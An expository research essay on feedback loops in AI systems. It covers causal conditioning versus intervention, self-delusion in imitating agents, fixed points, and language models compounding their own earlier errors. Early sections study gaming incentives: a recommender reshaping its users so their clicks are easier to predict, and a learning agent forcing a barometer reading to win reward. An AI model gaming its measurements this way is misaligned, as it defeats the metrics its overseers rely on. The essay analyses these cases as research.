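# Reasoning about AI systems whose outputs feed back into their own future inputs

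## What changes when a system's outputs return as its inputs

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a thermostat switches on the heating, which warms the room, and the warmer room makes the thermostat switch the heating off. Many AI systems are also part of feedback loops. A chatbot's reply becomes part of the conversation it uses to produce its next reply. A video recommender's suggestions change what people watch, and engineers then retrain the recommender on that viewing data.

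Textbook prediction assumes that a prediction does not affect the outcome, as a weather forecast does not affect whether it rains. Machine learning usually adds the assumption that all the data, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If that holds, a model that does well on past cases held out from training should do about as well on new ones, and it can raise its score only by predicting better.

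A loop undoes this, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can gain by predicting better, or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will meet snowy roads in winter whatever it predicts, so that shift doesn't count. Nor is the self-caused kind always bad. A collision alert that works will make its own warnings come out false, because the driver brakes. (Anyone who scored the alert purely on accuracy would mark it down for this.)

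### Four routes back to the input

The shortest feedback loop occurs within a single run, through the model's context. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) observe in *Predictive Minds* that the model's own output thus becomes part of its input, with nothing to distinguish the two. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot distinguish their own actions from outside influences. They also suggest that marking which words are the model's and which are the user's could help.

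An output can also return through the world while the system is in use. This happens with the collision alert, and with a software agent that edits a file and later reopens it. The loop can be fast or slow, but something outside the system must change and the system must take in that change.

A system's outputs may also return to it through a person or another system. A user asks a chatbot for a plan, carries it out and reports back, or one firm's pricing program cuts a price and a rival's program responds. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat people, other agents and the environment as separate places where loops form, and argue that a whole system can behave quite differently from its parts. This route is worth separating from the last one because a person or a pricing program may adapt to the system, and may even try to predict it, whereas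 a road does not learn from the alerts that drivers get on it.

The slowest feedback route is usually through the data used to train the next model. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three forms of this loop, each tighter than the last, meaning that the delay is shorter, successive versions of the model share more weights, and more of the training data comes from the interaction. In the loosest, a model's text ends up on the web and nobody filters it out before training a successor. In the middle form, developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users. In the tightest, the model updates continuously on its outputs and the users' responses. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) defines a loop through the model as one in which the new data depend on the decisions taken. If the training set grows only with data that would arrive regardless, the paper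 classifies the system as open-loop with memory.

That classification instead divides loops by which part of a decision process the decision feeds back into, giving five types: sampling, individual, feature, model and outcome loops. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 27 papers, many of them about fairness, and presents the same five types, claiming only that they cover all the cases found in that literature. The five types suit lending or hiring, where each decision concerns one person. They have no obvious place for a language model's context, so the four routes work better here.

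### Seeing the barometer fall and pushing the needle

When air pressure drops, the reading on a barometer drops, and a storm often follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example to distinguish correlation from causation. In a causal graph, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The graph for this example has one arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the weather. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes the reading and the weather informative about each other although neither affects the other.

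Someone who sees a barometer's reading fall should expect a storm. Revising a probability on learning that something happened is called conditioning, and the result is written P(storm | low reading). Pushing the needle down with a finger is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The resulting probability is written P(storm | do(low reading)), and here it equals P(storm) because the push gives no evidence about the weather.

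The graph gives a recipe for the calculation. It lets a reasoner write the probability of any combination of the three variables as a product:

P(pressure, reading, weather) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(weather | pressure).

Intervening on the reading means deleting the middle factor, setting the reading to its chosen value, and leaving the other two factors alone. This removes the arrow into the reading from the graph.

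*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a toy example. A dog wants to walk in the sun, and its house contains a barometer with a button that forces the reading to high. High and low pressure are equally likely. The barometer is right nine times in ten, and the weather matches the pressure nine times in ten. If the barometer reads high without the button being pressed, the pressure is high with probability 0.9, so the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the dog presses the button, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and the chance of sun is 0.5.

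The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that an experimenter testing whether a barometer's reading causes storms has to set the dial independently of the atmospheric pressure, perhaps with a randomising device. Someone who pushes the needle down whenever the sky darkens will find that storms follow the pushes, even though the pushes don't cause them. AI systems produce most of their outputs in response to their inputs, so a log of what a system did and what happened next is full of similar confounding. An analyst cannot read the effects of the system's actions directly from that log.

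An observer can sometimes learn by acting what it could not learn by watching. In an example from Ortega's *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014), an observer does not know whether the weather drives the barometer or the barometer drives the weather, and gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. Both fit the recorded correlation equally well, so further watching will never separate them. The observer then sets the barometer by hand to the value that usually accompanies sun, and it rains. Rain had probability 1/4 if the barometer drives the weather and 1/2 if the weather drives the barometer, so the probability that the weather drives the barometer rises to 2/3. Ortega concludes that an agent has to keep its actions and its observations apart, because they call for different updates.

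### Two assumptions called Markov

Two assumptions named after the mathematician Andrei Markov are easily confused. The Markov process assumption is that, given the present state, the past gives no further information about the future, so a reasoner can ignore history. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable in a causal graph is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. This lets a reasoner ignore most other variables. For instance, once the air pressure is known, the barometer reading doesn't improve a storm forecast.

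Whether the process assumption holds depends on what the state includes. Ashton's dog can see the weather and the reading, but its state doesn't record whether it has just pressed the button. A high reading can therefore mean either a 0.82 or a 0.5 chance of sun, depending on that past action, so the assumption fails.

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms (programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) on this problem, ten times each, with the pressure hidden. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the reading was low, then walk out without a coat once the reading was high. A2C, which learns only from its current behaviour, learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading without pressing the button. DQN's average reward was 2.05 and A2C's was 4.15.

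The gap is about what the payoffs predict. Going out without a coat scores 8 in sun and −8 in rain, and each period spent waiting or pressing subtracts 1. Going out after an unforced high reading is therefore worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average, and going out after a forced one is worth 0. The reading starts high half the time and the dog presses the other half, so the pressing strategy should earn about (5.12 − 1) / 2 = 2.06.

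Ashton suggests that DQN's store mixes rewards from honest and forced readings, while A2C's current behaviour carries information about recent presses. Ashton did not test this hypothesis separately, and A2C's success came as a surprise. We also can't tell how common the error is from one toy problem with default settings, but the problem does show that a learner can make its own state misleading by acting. Adding the last press to the state would fix this version of the problem. It would not be enough in Ashton's second version, where the pressure stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75, because older readings then also carry information about the present pressure.

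The causal Markov condition can fail for different reasons. If the graph leaves out pressure, the barometer reading and the storm are correlated but have no connection in the graph. If the graph includes pressure but records it only as "high" or "low", the exact barometer reading still gives information about how low the pressure is, and so about the storm. Philosophers also dispute whether the condition holds for genuinely random processes, but omitted and coarsely measured causes are the more pressing problems in practice.

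Neither assumption guarantees the other. The full graph of Ashton's problem satisfies the causal condition even though the dog's limited state violates the process assumption. Conversely, a Markov process run backwards is still a Markov process, but no one would read its reversed arrows as causes.

Loops also strain the graphs themselves. Standard causal graphs forbid any path of arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. The usual way out is to give each moment its own variable, so that today's forecast affects today's crowd, which affects tomorrow's forecast. (The same device works for two pricing programs that answer each other in turn. If they react many times between one recorded price and the next, a graph of the recorded prices may have to keep the cycle.)

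Even when time is represented explicitly, a familiar test for whether a system draws on the future can mislead if the system's outputs affect its later inputs. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) describes a system as a map from input sequences to output sequences, with a hidden state that carries memory forward. When outputs cannot influence later inputs, a system that does not draw on the future passes a simple check: given the past inputs, the future inputs provide no further information about the past outputs. But a chatbot's answer influences the user's next question, so that question is evidence about the answer. The check then fails even though the chatbot did not draw on the future. The paper restricts the check to systems without feedback and leaves extending its results to systems with feedback as an open challenge.

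### Fixed points and feedback strength

Suppose a town announces how many thousand visitors it expects at its yearly fair. One thousand come regardless, and a larger forecast draws more, because people like a crowd. If the town announces x, attendance is

x' = c + kx,

with c = 1. The number k is the feedback strength: how much a small change in the output has grown or shrunk after one trip round the loop. Each year the town announces the previous year's attendance.

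Take k = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0. Attendance over the years is 1, then 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and it settles at 2. A forecast of 2 produces an attendance of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so it is accurate once the town has announced it. Such a value, which the loop returns unchanged, is a fixed point. In general it lies at x* = c / (1 − k), and a line of algebra gives

x' − x* = k(x − x*).

Each trip multiplies the distance from the fixed point by k. The distance shrinks if k is between −1 and 1, and grows if k is above 1 or below −1. If k = 1, there is no fixed point, because each trip adds c.

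With k = 1.2 a fixed point still exists at −5, because 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, but the process moves away from it. Visitor numbers can't be negative, so let x be a quantity that can, and start it at −4.9. The distance from the fixed point is 0.1 at first, about 0.6 after ten trips, 3.8 after twenty and nearly 24 after thirty. An unstable loop like this looks stable for a while. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) relays a similar warning that the effects of a deployed model's loop may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time.

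Feedback strength can also be negative. If people avoid crowds, a high forecast keeps them away, which makes the forecast wrong. Attendance then alternates above and below its fixed point, in swings that shrink when k = −0.5 and grow when k = −1.2.

Real loops rarely follow a straight line for long. A fair with k = 1.2 would eventually run out of people to attract, so the line would bend, and a second fixed point might appear at a higher value. Near any fixed point, the curve's slope at that point takes the place of k.

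The town also doesn't have to repeat the loop to find its fixed point. If it knew c and k, it could calculate the fixed point of 2,000 visitors and announce it in the first year. The accuracy of that forecast would not make 2,000 the best turnout for the town. The difference between an accurate forecast and the best outcome becomes important in performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts.

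### Three questions for any loop

- What does the reasoner condition on? An agent that counts its own action as evidence about hidden facts, as though it had watched somebody else act, makes the error called self-delusion.
- What counts as the state? For a chatbot it might be the last message, the whole conversation, or the conversation together with whatever the user has come to believe. A pattern that looks like dependence on the distant past may only mean that the chosen state is too small.
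- Does a fixed point exist, and does the process reach it? The answer can depend on where the process starts, and on whether someone calculates the fixed point in advance or the system has to find it by going round.

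## An imitating agent that treats its own choice as evidence

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An engineer records many rounds, noting which box the expert opened and what was inside but not what the expert knew, and fits a probabilistic model to the records. The model then takes the expert's place without being told where the prize is. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses this prize-or-frog problem to show that a model can predict an expert as well as possible and still mistake its own action for evidence once it acts for itself, an error called self-delusion.

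### Watching the expert, then replacing it

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that is opened, and o its contents. θ is a hidden confounder because it affects both the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box.

While the expert plays, the model does well. It gives each box probability 1/2 until the expert moves. If the expert opens box 1, only θ = 1 fits that choice, so

P(prize | a = 1) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

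Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about θ, so the best it can do is open each box with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. If the program feeds that choice back into the model like any other recorded event, the same calculation again gives a prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2. But the model picked at random, so it will find a frog half the time.

Treating the choice as an intervention removes the arrow from θ to a. The probability of each arrangement stays at 1/2, and

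P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The correction affects what the agent does after choosing a box, such as betting on the contents or reacting to a frog, but in a single round it doesn't help the agent find the prize. An agent that has conditioned on its own choice can't update when it finds a frog in box 1, because its model assigns "box 1, frog" probability zero under both arrangements and the update divides zero by zero. The corrected agent infers that the prize is in box 2.

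The two posteriors, up to rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1, are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would make this choice if θ were true. When the expert chose, the factor belongs there, because the choice reflected what the expert knew. When the model chose, the factor has to go. The outcome counts in both cases, so the agent can still learn from what its action brought about. (The deluded agent's probabilities obey all the laws of probability, so a check of their internal consistency need not reveal the error.)

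Control engineers rarely run into this problem. Ortega and colleagues explain that control formulas treat an action as a setting the controller picks, so they don't include a probability for it. The problem arises when someone builds an agent from a model that predicts the whole interaction, including the actions. The paper also draws a parallel with the brain, which sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command, and this may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

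### Past actions as interventions, past observations as conditions

An earlier thought experiment, in Ortega and Braun (2008), *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, shows how the correction extends to many steps. A statistician observes a data point x₁ from a source, updates her model and simulates a second point x₂ from it. She would not count x₂ as data. The source then takes in x₂ and produces a third point x₃ that depends on it. She needs x₂ to interpret x₃, so she treats x₂ as a condition under which x₃ arose but leaves out the probability of x₂ itself.

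For an agent that has acted and observed t times, the same reasoning gives

P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × … × P(oₜ | θ, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ).

The agent then weights what the expert would do under each θ by the posterior probability of that θ, and draws its next action from the mixture. Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. They derive it by finding the agent that deviates least, on average, from the expert suited to the actual environment. This minimisation gives the Bayesian control rule if past actions are treated as interventions, but the deluded agent if they are treated as ordinary data. The rule does not maximise a reward, and *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) stresses how different this is from choosing the best policy for a given utility.

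The multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, shows how much damage the extra factor can do. In Ortega and colleagues' version, one of five arms pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. That result is three times as likely if some other arm is best, so the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. An agent that conditions on its own pull also multiplies the odds on arm 3 by 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any particular other arm. The odds on arm 3 therefore double overall, and its probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3, even though the pull failed.

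Such an agent may never recover from a false belief. When it is nearly certain that a wrong arm is the best one, its own choices add about 0.90 to that arm's lead over the right arm in an average round, and the payouts subtract only about 0.38. Both figures are in log odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. If the agent drops the action factor, only the payouts count, and the false belief wears away.

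Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the agent settles on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, while with intervention it mostly pulls the best arm by the end of all three. But these runs can't be typical of an agent built from the stated numbers. Such an agent never pulls any arm with probability above 0.6, so the eighteen consecutive pulls of arm 3 in one run would happen about once in 10,000 tries at most.

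Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They simulated a similar five-armed problem for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each of many noise levels. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The agent that treated its pulls as the expert's did so only at some noise levels. At others it kept repeating its first, random choice and so was right in only a fifth of the episodes. The boundary between success and failure was sharp, which makes sense if the result depends on whether the false evidence from actions outweighs the true evidence from feedback. This second agent was less prone to failure when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's choices then depended less on θ and the agent could wrongly infer less from copying them.

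### Thompson sampling, and when it catches up with the expert

Drawing an action from the mixture is equivalent to drawing one θ at random from the agent's posterior, then doing what the expert would do if that θ were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that many people use as a rule of thumb for bandit problems. Ortega and colleagues point out that here it follows from the causal argument. It also makes the agent explore. The agent tries different actions while its posterior is spread out, because successive draws differ. As evidence builds up, the draws become more similar and the agent acts increasingly like the expert.

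It does not always get there. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, prove convergence for a finite set of hypotheses under two conditions:

- **Boundedness.** The accumulated evidence between any two hypotheses must stay within a fixed distance of its average course, whichever policies the agent has followed along the way. Otherwise a run of bad luck could all but rule out the truth.
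- **Consistency.** If two hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent following the right policy, they must also recommend the same policy in the long run. Imagine two maps of a town that agree about the left bank of the river and differ about the right bank. Each map comes with a route, and the routes differ, but both stay on the left bank. Nothing the agent sees can tell it which map is correct, so it may go on switching between the routes.

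*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) covers a much wider class of environments, including ones with hidden states and long memory. It shows that a variant of the method eventually performs, on average, as well as an optimal agent. The proof that total loss grows more slowly than time requires the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If an agent must choose between two bridges and only one will hold, later learning can't make up for its disadvantage against an expert who knows which one.

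Swamy and colleagues require recoverability too, and they also require that the history eventually reveal the hidden fact. The second condition is plausible if the fact stays fixed throughout an episode, as the best arm does. If the fact changes at every step and affects only that step, a longer history doesn't help.

### Why the records alone are not enough

The engineer's records contain only the entries "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", never a frog. The records would look the same if both boxes always contained a prize and the expert picked at random, and in that world P(prize | do(a)) really is 1. More rounds with the same expert would never show whether the expert knew where the prize was or both boxes always had one, so someone has to supply that information.

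The direction of causation also matters. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The joint distribution of θ, a and o is the same as with the knowing expert, but now the choice affects θ, so P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1 and the player can be confident that the prize is in the chosen box. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing the order of the two variables. The rule "treat your own actions as interventions" therefore needs a causal graph. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that causal methods need assumptions that often cannot be tested with the available data.

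### Teaching a sequence model the difference

A neural network trained to predict the next symbol has no causal graph to cut. Ortega and colleagues instead change the training so that minimising error in the usual way produces the right answer.

1. The trainer draws θ and shows it to the expert but not to the network.
2. The network gives a probability for each possible action and samples one, a.
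3. The expert reveals the action ā that it would have taken at this point. The network pays a penalty of −log P(ā), and the trainer then discards ā.
4. The network's own action a goes into the history, and the environment responds to it with an observation o.
5. The network also predicts o and pays a penalty of −log P(o).

The penalty for observations is the factual signal, since o really happened, while the penalty for actions is the counterfactual signal, since it depends on what the expert would have done.

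In recorded demonstrations, the probability of a first step is P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a). In this training it is P(θ) × π(a) × P(o | θ, a), where π is the network's own rule for choosing. The network has no access to θ, so π(a) is the same for every θ and cancels out of the posterior over θ, leaving the interventional posterior. A flexible enough network that minimises both penalties will approximate this posterior without representing a causal graph.

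The method requires an expert who knows θ and can comment on whatever the network does. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because if the network chooses box 2 where the recorded expert chose box 1, the recording does not show what would have followed. The trainer also cannot switch to another recording that begins with box 2, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that one. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and no number of recordings is enough to solve it without assumptions about θ.

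In a chatbot conversation, any word may come from either the user or the model, so a network has to learn each symbol in two versions, observed and self-produced. For three binary symbols, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

Developers now use a related method called on-policy self-distillation. A language model attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model that can see the reference solution acts as its teacher, giving probabilities for each next token. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that took over from failed attempts reached a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. The student cannot fully copy that advantage. At best, it can match the teacher's probabilities averaged over the solutions that are plausible given the text so far. This average has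 the same form as the mixture in the Bayesian control rule. The paper predicts that matching this average can make the student less certain.

Averaging can also remove all the information in the teacher's advice, as *PAST* (2026) proves with a small example. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all the same. The teacher sees a hidden random bit and writes it in every position, so it always succeeds. The student's unfinished string carries no information about that bit, so the averaged advice at each position is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The student was already choosing bits that way, so it still succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 1 in 500 for ten bits. An imitator trained on the teacher's finished strings would do much better, because it would learn to repeat its own first bit. It would be correct to treat that bit as settling the matter, because the test accepts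 either string and the first bit therefore sets the target, just as the player's choice does when the host places the prize afterwards.

### Where plain conditioning is harmless

If the agent can see θ, its action provides no further evidence about θ, so conditioning and intervening on the action give the same prediction: P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)).

Observations that nearly reveal θ come close to this. Suppose a note on the boxes names the one with the prize and is right 99 times in 100. An agent that imitates the expert will follow the note 99% of the time and then expect a prize with probability 1 instead of 0.99, a negligible error. In the other 1% of cases it opens the other box and again expects a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is 0.01. The average error is only about 0.02, but half of it comes from these rare cases.

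*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, gives a similar criterion. Information that only the teacher has is safe to learn from if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose it. One sign of harm is that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating, which a student that doesn't know the answer shouldn't learn to do.

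### Asking a model for actions that go with success

In goal-conditioned planning, a developer trains a model on recorded behaviour and its results, then tells it that the result is a success and has it generate the actions that usually go with success. Ortega and colleagues argue that this fails in general when a variable θ is hidden, because choosing the goal is itself an action, and conditioning on it introduces false information about θ.

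For example, a mountain pass is open half the time, and a driver who takes it arrives on time only if it is open. The motorway gets drivers there on time on 60% of trips. Local drivers know whether the pass is open, and take it when it is. Half of all trips are punctual trips over the pass and 30% are punctual trips on the motorway, so 5/8 of punctual trips use the pass. A planner that conditions on arriving on time will choose the pass with probability 0.625. But it can't see whether the pass is open, so it would do better to always take the motorway.

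Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, propose retraining such a model on its own behaviour, which requires no expert. If the planner repeatedly retrains on its own punctual trips, the share of those trips that use the pass falls from 62.5% to 58%, then 54%, then 49%, and continues to fall. The planner's own choices do not depend on the state of the pass, so the false evidence disappears from the data.

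Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't depend on hidden facts about the world. In a three-round card game, a player who plays diamonds every time wins for certain, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and everyone else loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that conditions on winning will therefore usually start with a heart, as if a random player would play the remaining rounds, even though the model would play them perfectly after a diamond. Retraining it repeatedly on its own wins raises the share of diamond openings from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy when the state is fully visible and the original players sometimes tried every action. In their test on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's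 average score when going first from 0.71 to 0.83. The measured gap between the model's goal-directed and ordinary play did not shrink steadily, but the theory guarantees that it shrinks only in the limit.

### Do trained models make the error?

Small networks can treat their own choices as evidence when trained on certain kinds of data. Douglas and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew their correct settings. The network learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches, and it predicted the same result after its own guesses. Retraining on its own games, with failures marked as failures, made it more accurate about whether it had opened the lock, cutting the measured delusion from 1.39 to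 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Robots trained on recordings did worse when they could also see their last few observations and actions. This did not happen when an expert gave feedback on the robots' own runs during training.

The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of play on a ten-armed bandit. A random policy had made the choices, and one action was then repeated up to 100 times, so how often an action appeared was unrelated to how good it was. The 2-billion-parameter model still chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, as an agent would if it assumed an expert had made the choices. The 27-billion-parameter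 model did so only 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the smaller model's own play cut its rate from 70% to 35% for histories with at most ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for longer ones.

The larger model instead settled early on the best arm it had tried and left about a third of the arms untried. When Schmied and colleagues had it try every arm first, it did almost as well as a standard near-optimal algorithm. So it could use payouts properly once it had them, and its problem was that it explored too little.

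Too little exploration looks much like self-delusion from the outside. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on bandit tasks lose less reward overall than models without this training, but more often abandon the best arm permanently. In a typical episode, they choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model two equally good arms. The models almost always began with the first arm, and early wins led them to keep choosing it. Both results fit an agent that treats its own choices as evidence, but also one that overvalues early rewards. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test that holds the payouts fixed and varies who made the choices.

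*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar experiment with questions instead of slot machines. A model was more likely to stick to its earlier answer if it could see that answer. When the experimenters attributed the answer to another model of similar size, seeing it made no significant difference: the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The model therefore treated its own answer differently from another model's, unlike the agent in the prize-or-frog problem, which cannot tell its own choice from an expert's. But it favored the wrong one, since another model's answer is independent evidence and its own is not. Some attachment to its own answer may still be reasonable, because a language model's earlier text can hold the result of work that it would otherwise have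 to repeat, whereas Ortega and colleagues assume an agent that computes its probabilities exactly. That would not explain why the same answer stopped having this effect when it was attributed to another model.

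## A language model that reads its own earlier mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task for language models that requires no outside knowledge or planning. A program gives the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn the program names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

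The model's earlier totals, right and wrong, stay in the context, so it reads them before it gives the next one. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when the context contains their earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

### If every step were a separate trial

The usual calculation for long tasks assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the length that a model completes half the time is

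n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

This gives about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks can hide progress.

The value of p does not stay constant. If it did, it would have to be about 0.955 for half the runs to fail by turn 15, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, and counted it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An error carried forward therefore counted only once, but accuracy still fell as the turns went on.

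Even a small rise in the error rate can shorten the tasks a model is able to complete. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate per step as growing linearly with depth. If the rate starts at 1% and grows by 0.02 percentage points per step, the task length that the model completes half the time is about 47 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%.

### Planting mistakes in the history

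Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with errors. Ordinary runs can't separate these causes, since a dictionary with awkward numbers could cause errors both early and late. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format at an error rate they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Setting the error rate themselves removed the confounding. If the inserted history has no errors, any fall in accuracy since turn 1 comes from length. Any further fall with a history of the same length but more errors comes from the errors.

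Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the rate of planted errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

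Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to produce the likeliest continuation of a text. A transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few worked examples. (There is a resemblance to self-delusion, except that here the answers serve as evidence about how reliable their writer is.)

Suppose the chance of an error on the next turn is 0.01 plus k times the share of errors so far, where k is the feedback strength. The share has a fixed point at 0.01 / (1 − k), which is 2% for k = 0.5 and 10% for k = 0.9. It approaches the higher value very slowly, because each new turn changes the share less than the one before. After 100 turns, the expected share is about 1.9% for k = 0.5 but only 4.1% for k = 0.9. A 100-turn test could therefore badly understate the long-run share of errors when feedback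 is strong.

Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake. Until then the history contains no mistakes, so the chance of a flawless run depends only on how the model performs after error-free histories. Qwen3-32B's early failures must have some other cause, such as length. Self-conditioning affects whether a run stays mostly correct after one mistake or accumulates many more, which matters most in tasks where a mistake can be tolerated or repaired.

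Evidence from less artificial tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of software agents and judged that roughly 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a failing plan because it has no better one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model and reports that actual runs tend to go either well or very badly. That pattern would fit a strong feedback loop, but also a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

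### What thinking before answering changes

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the planted error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to answer correctly, which may weaken their tendency to match the style of the preceding text. The system also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn largely from scratch.

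Prompting alone helped less. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemma 3 models still performed worse after histories with errors. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from this instruction and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Thinking also let models do far more in one reply. In these 2025 tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. DeepSeek-V3 without thinking could add up no more than six. Newer models have since replaced all three.

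Thinking does not remove the problem in every case. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. On problems from one mathematics contest, a single failed solution cut the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. The strongest models lost much less. Across four contests, one failed solution changed GPT-5's score by +1 to −6 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0 to −4. Each contest supplied only 10 to 21 problems, so the smaller changes may be noise.

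Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the failed draft than solutions written without it. This may explain the contrast with the running sum, since a failed proof contains steps that look worth reusing, while a model that recalculates the sum has no use for the old total.

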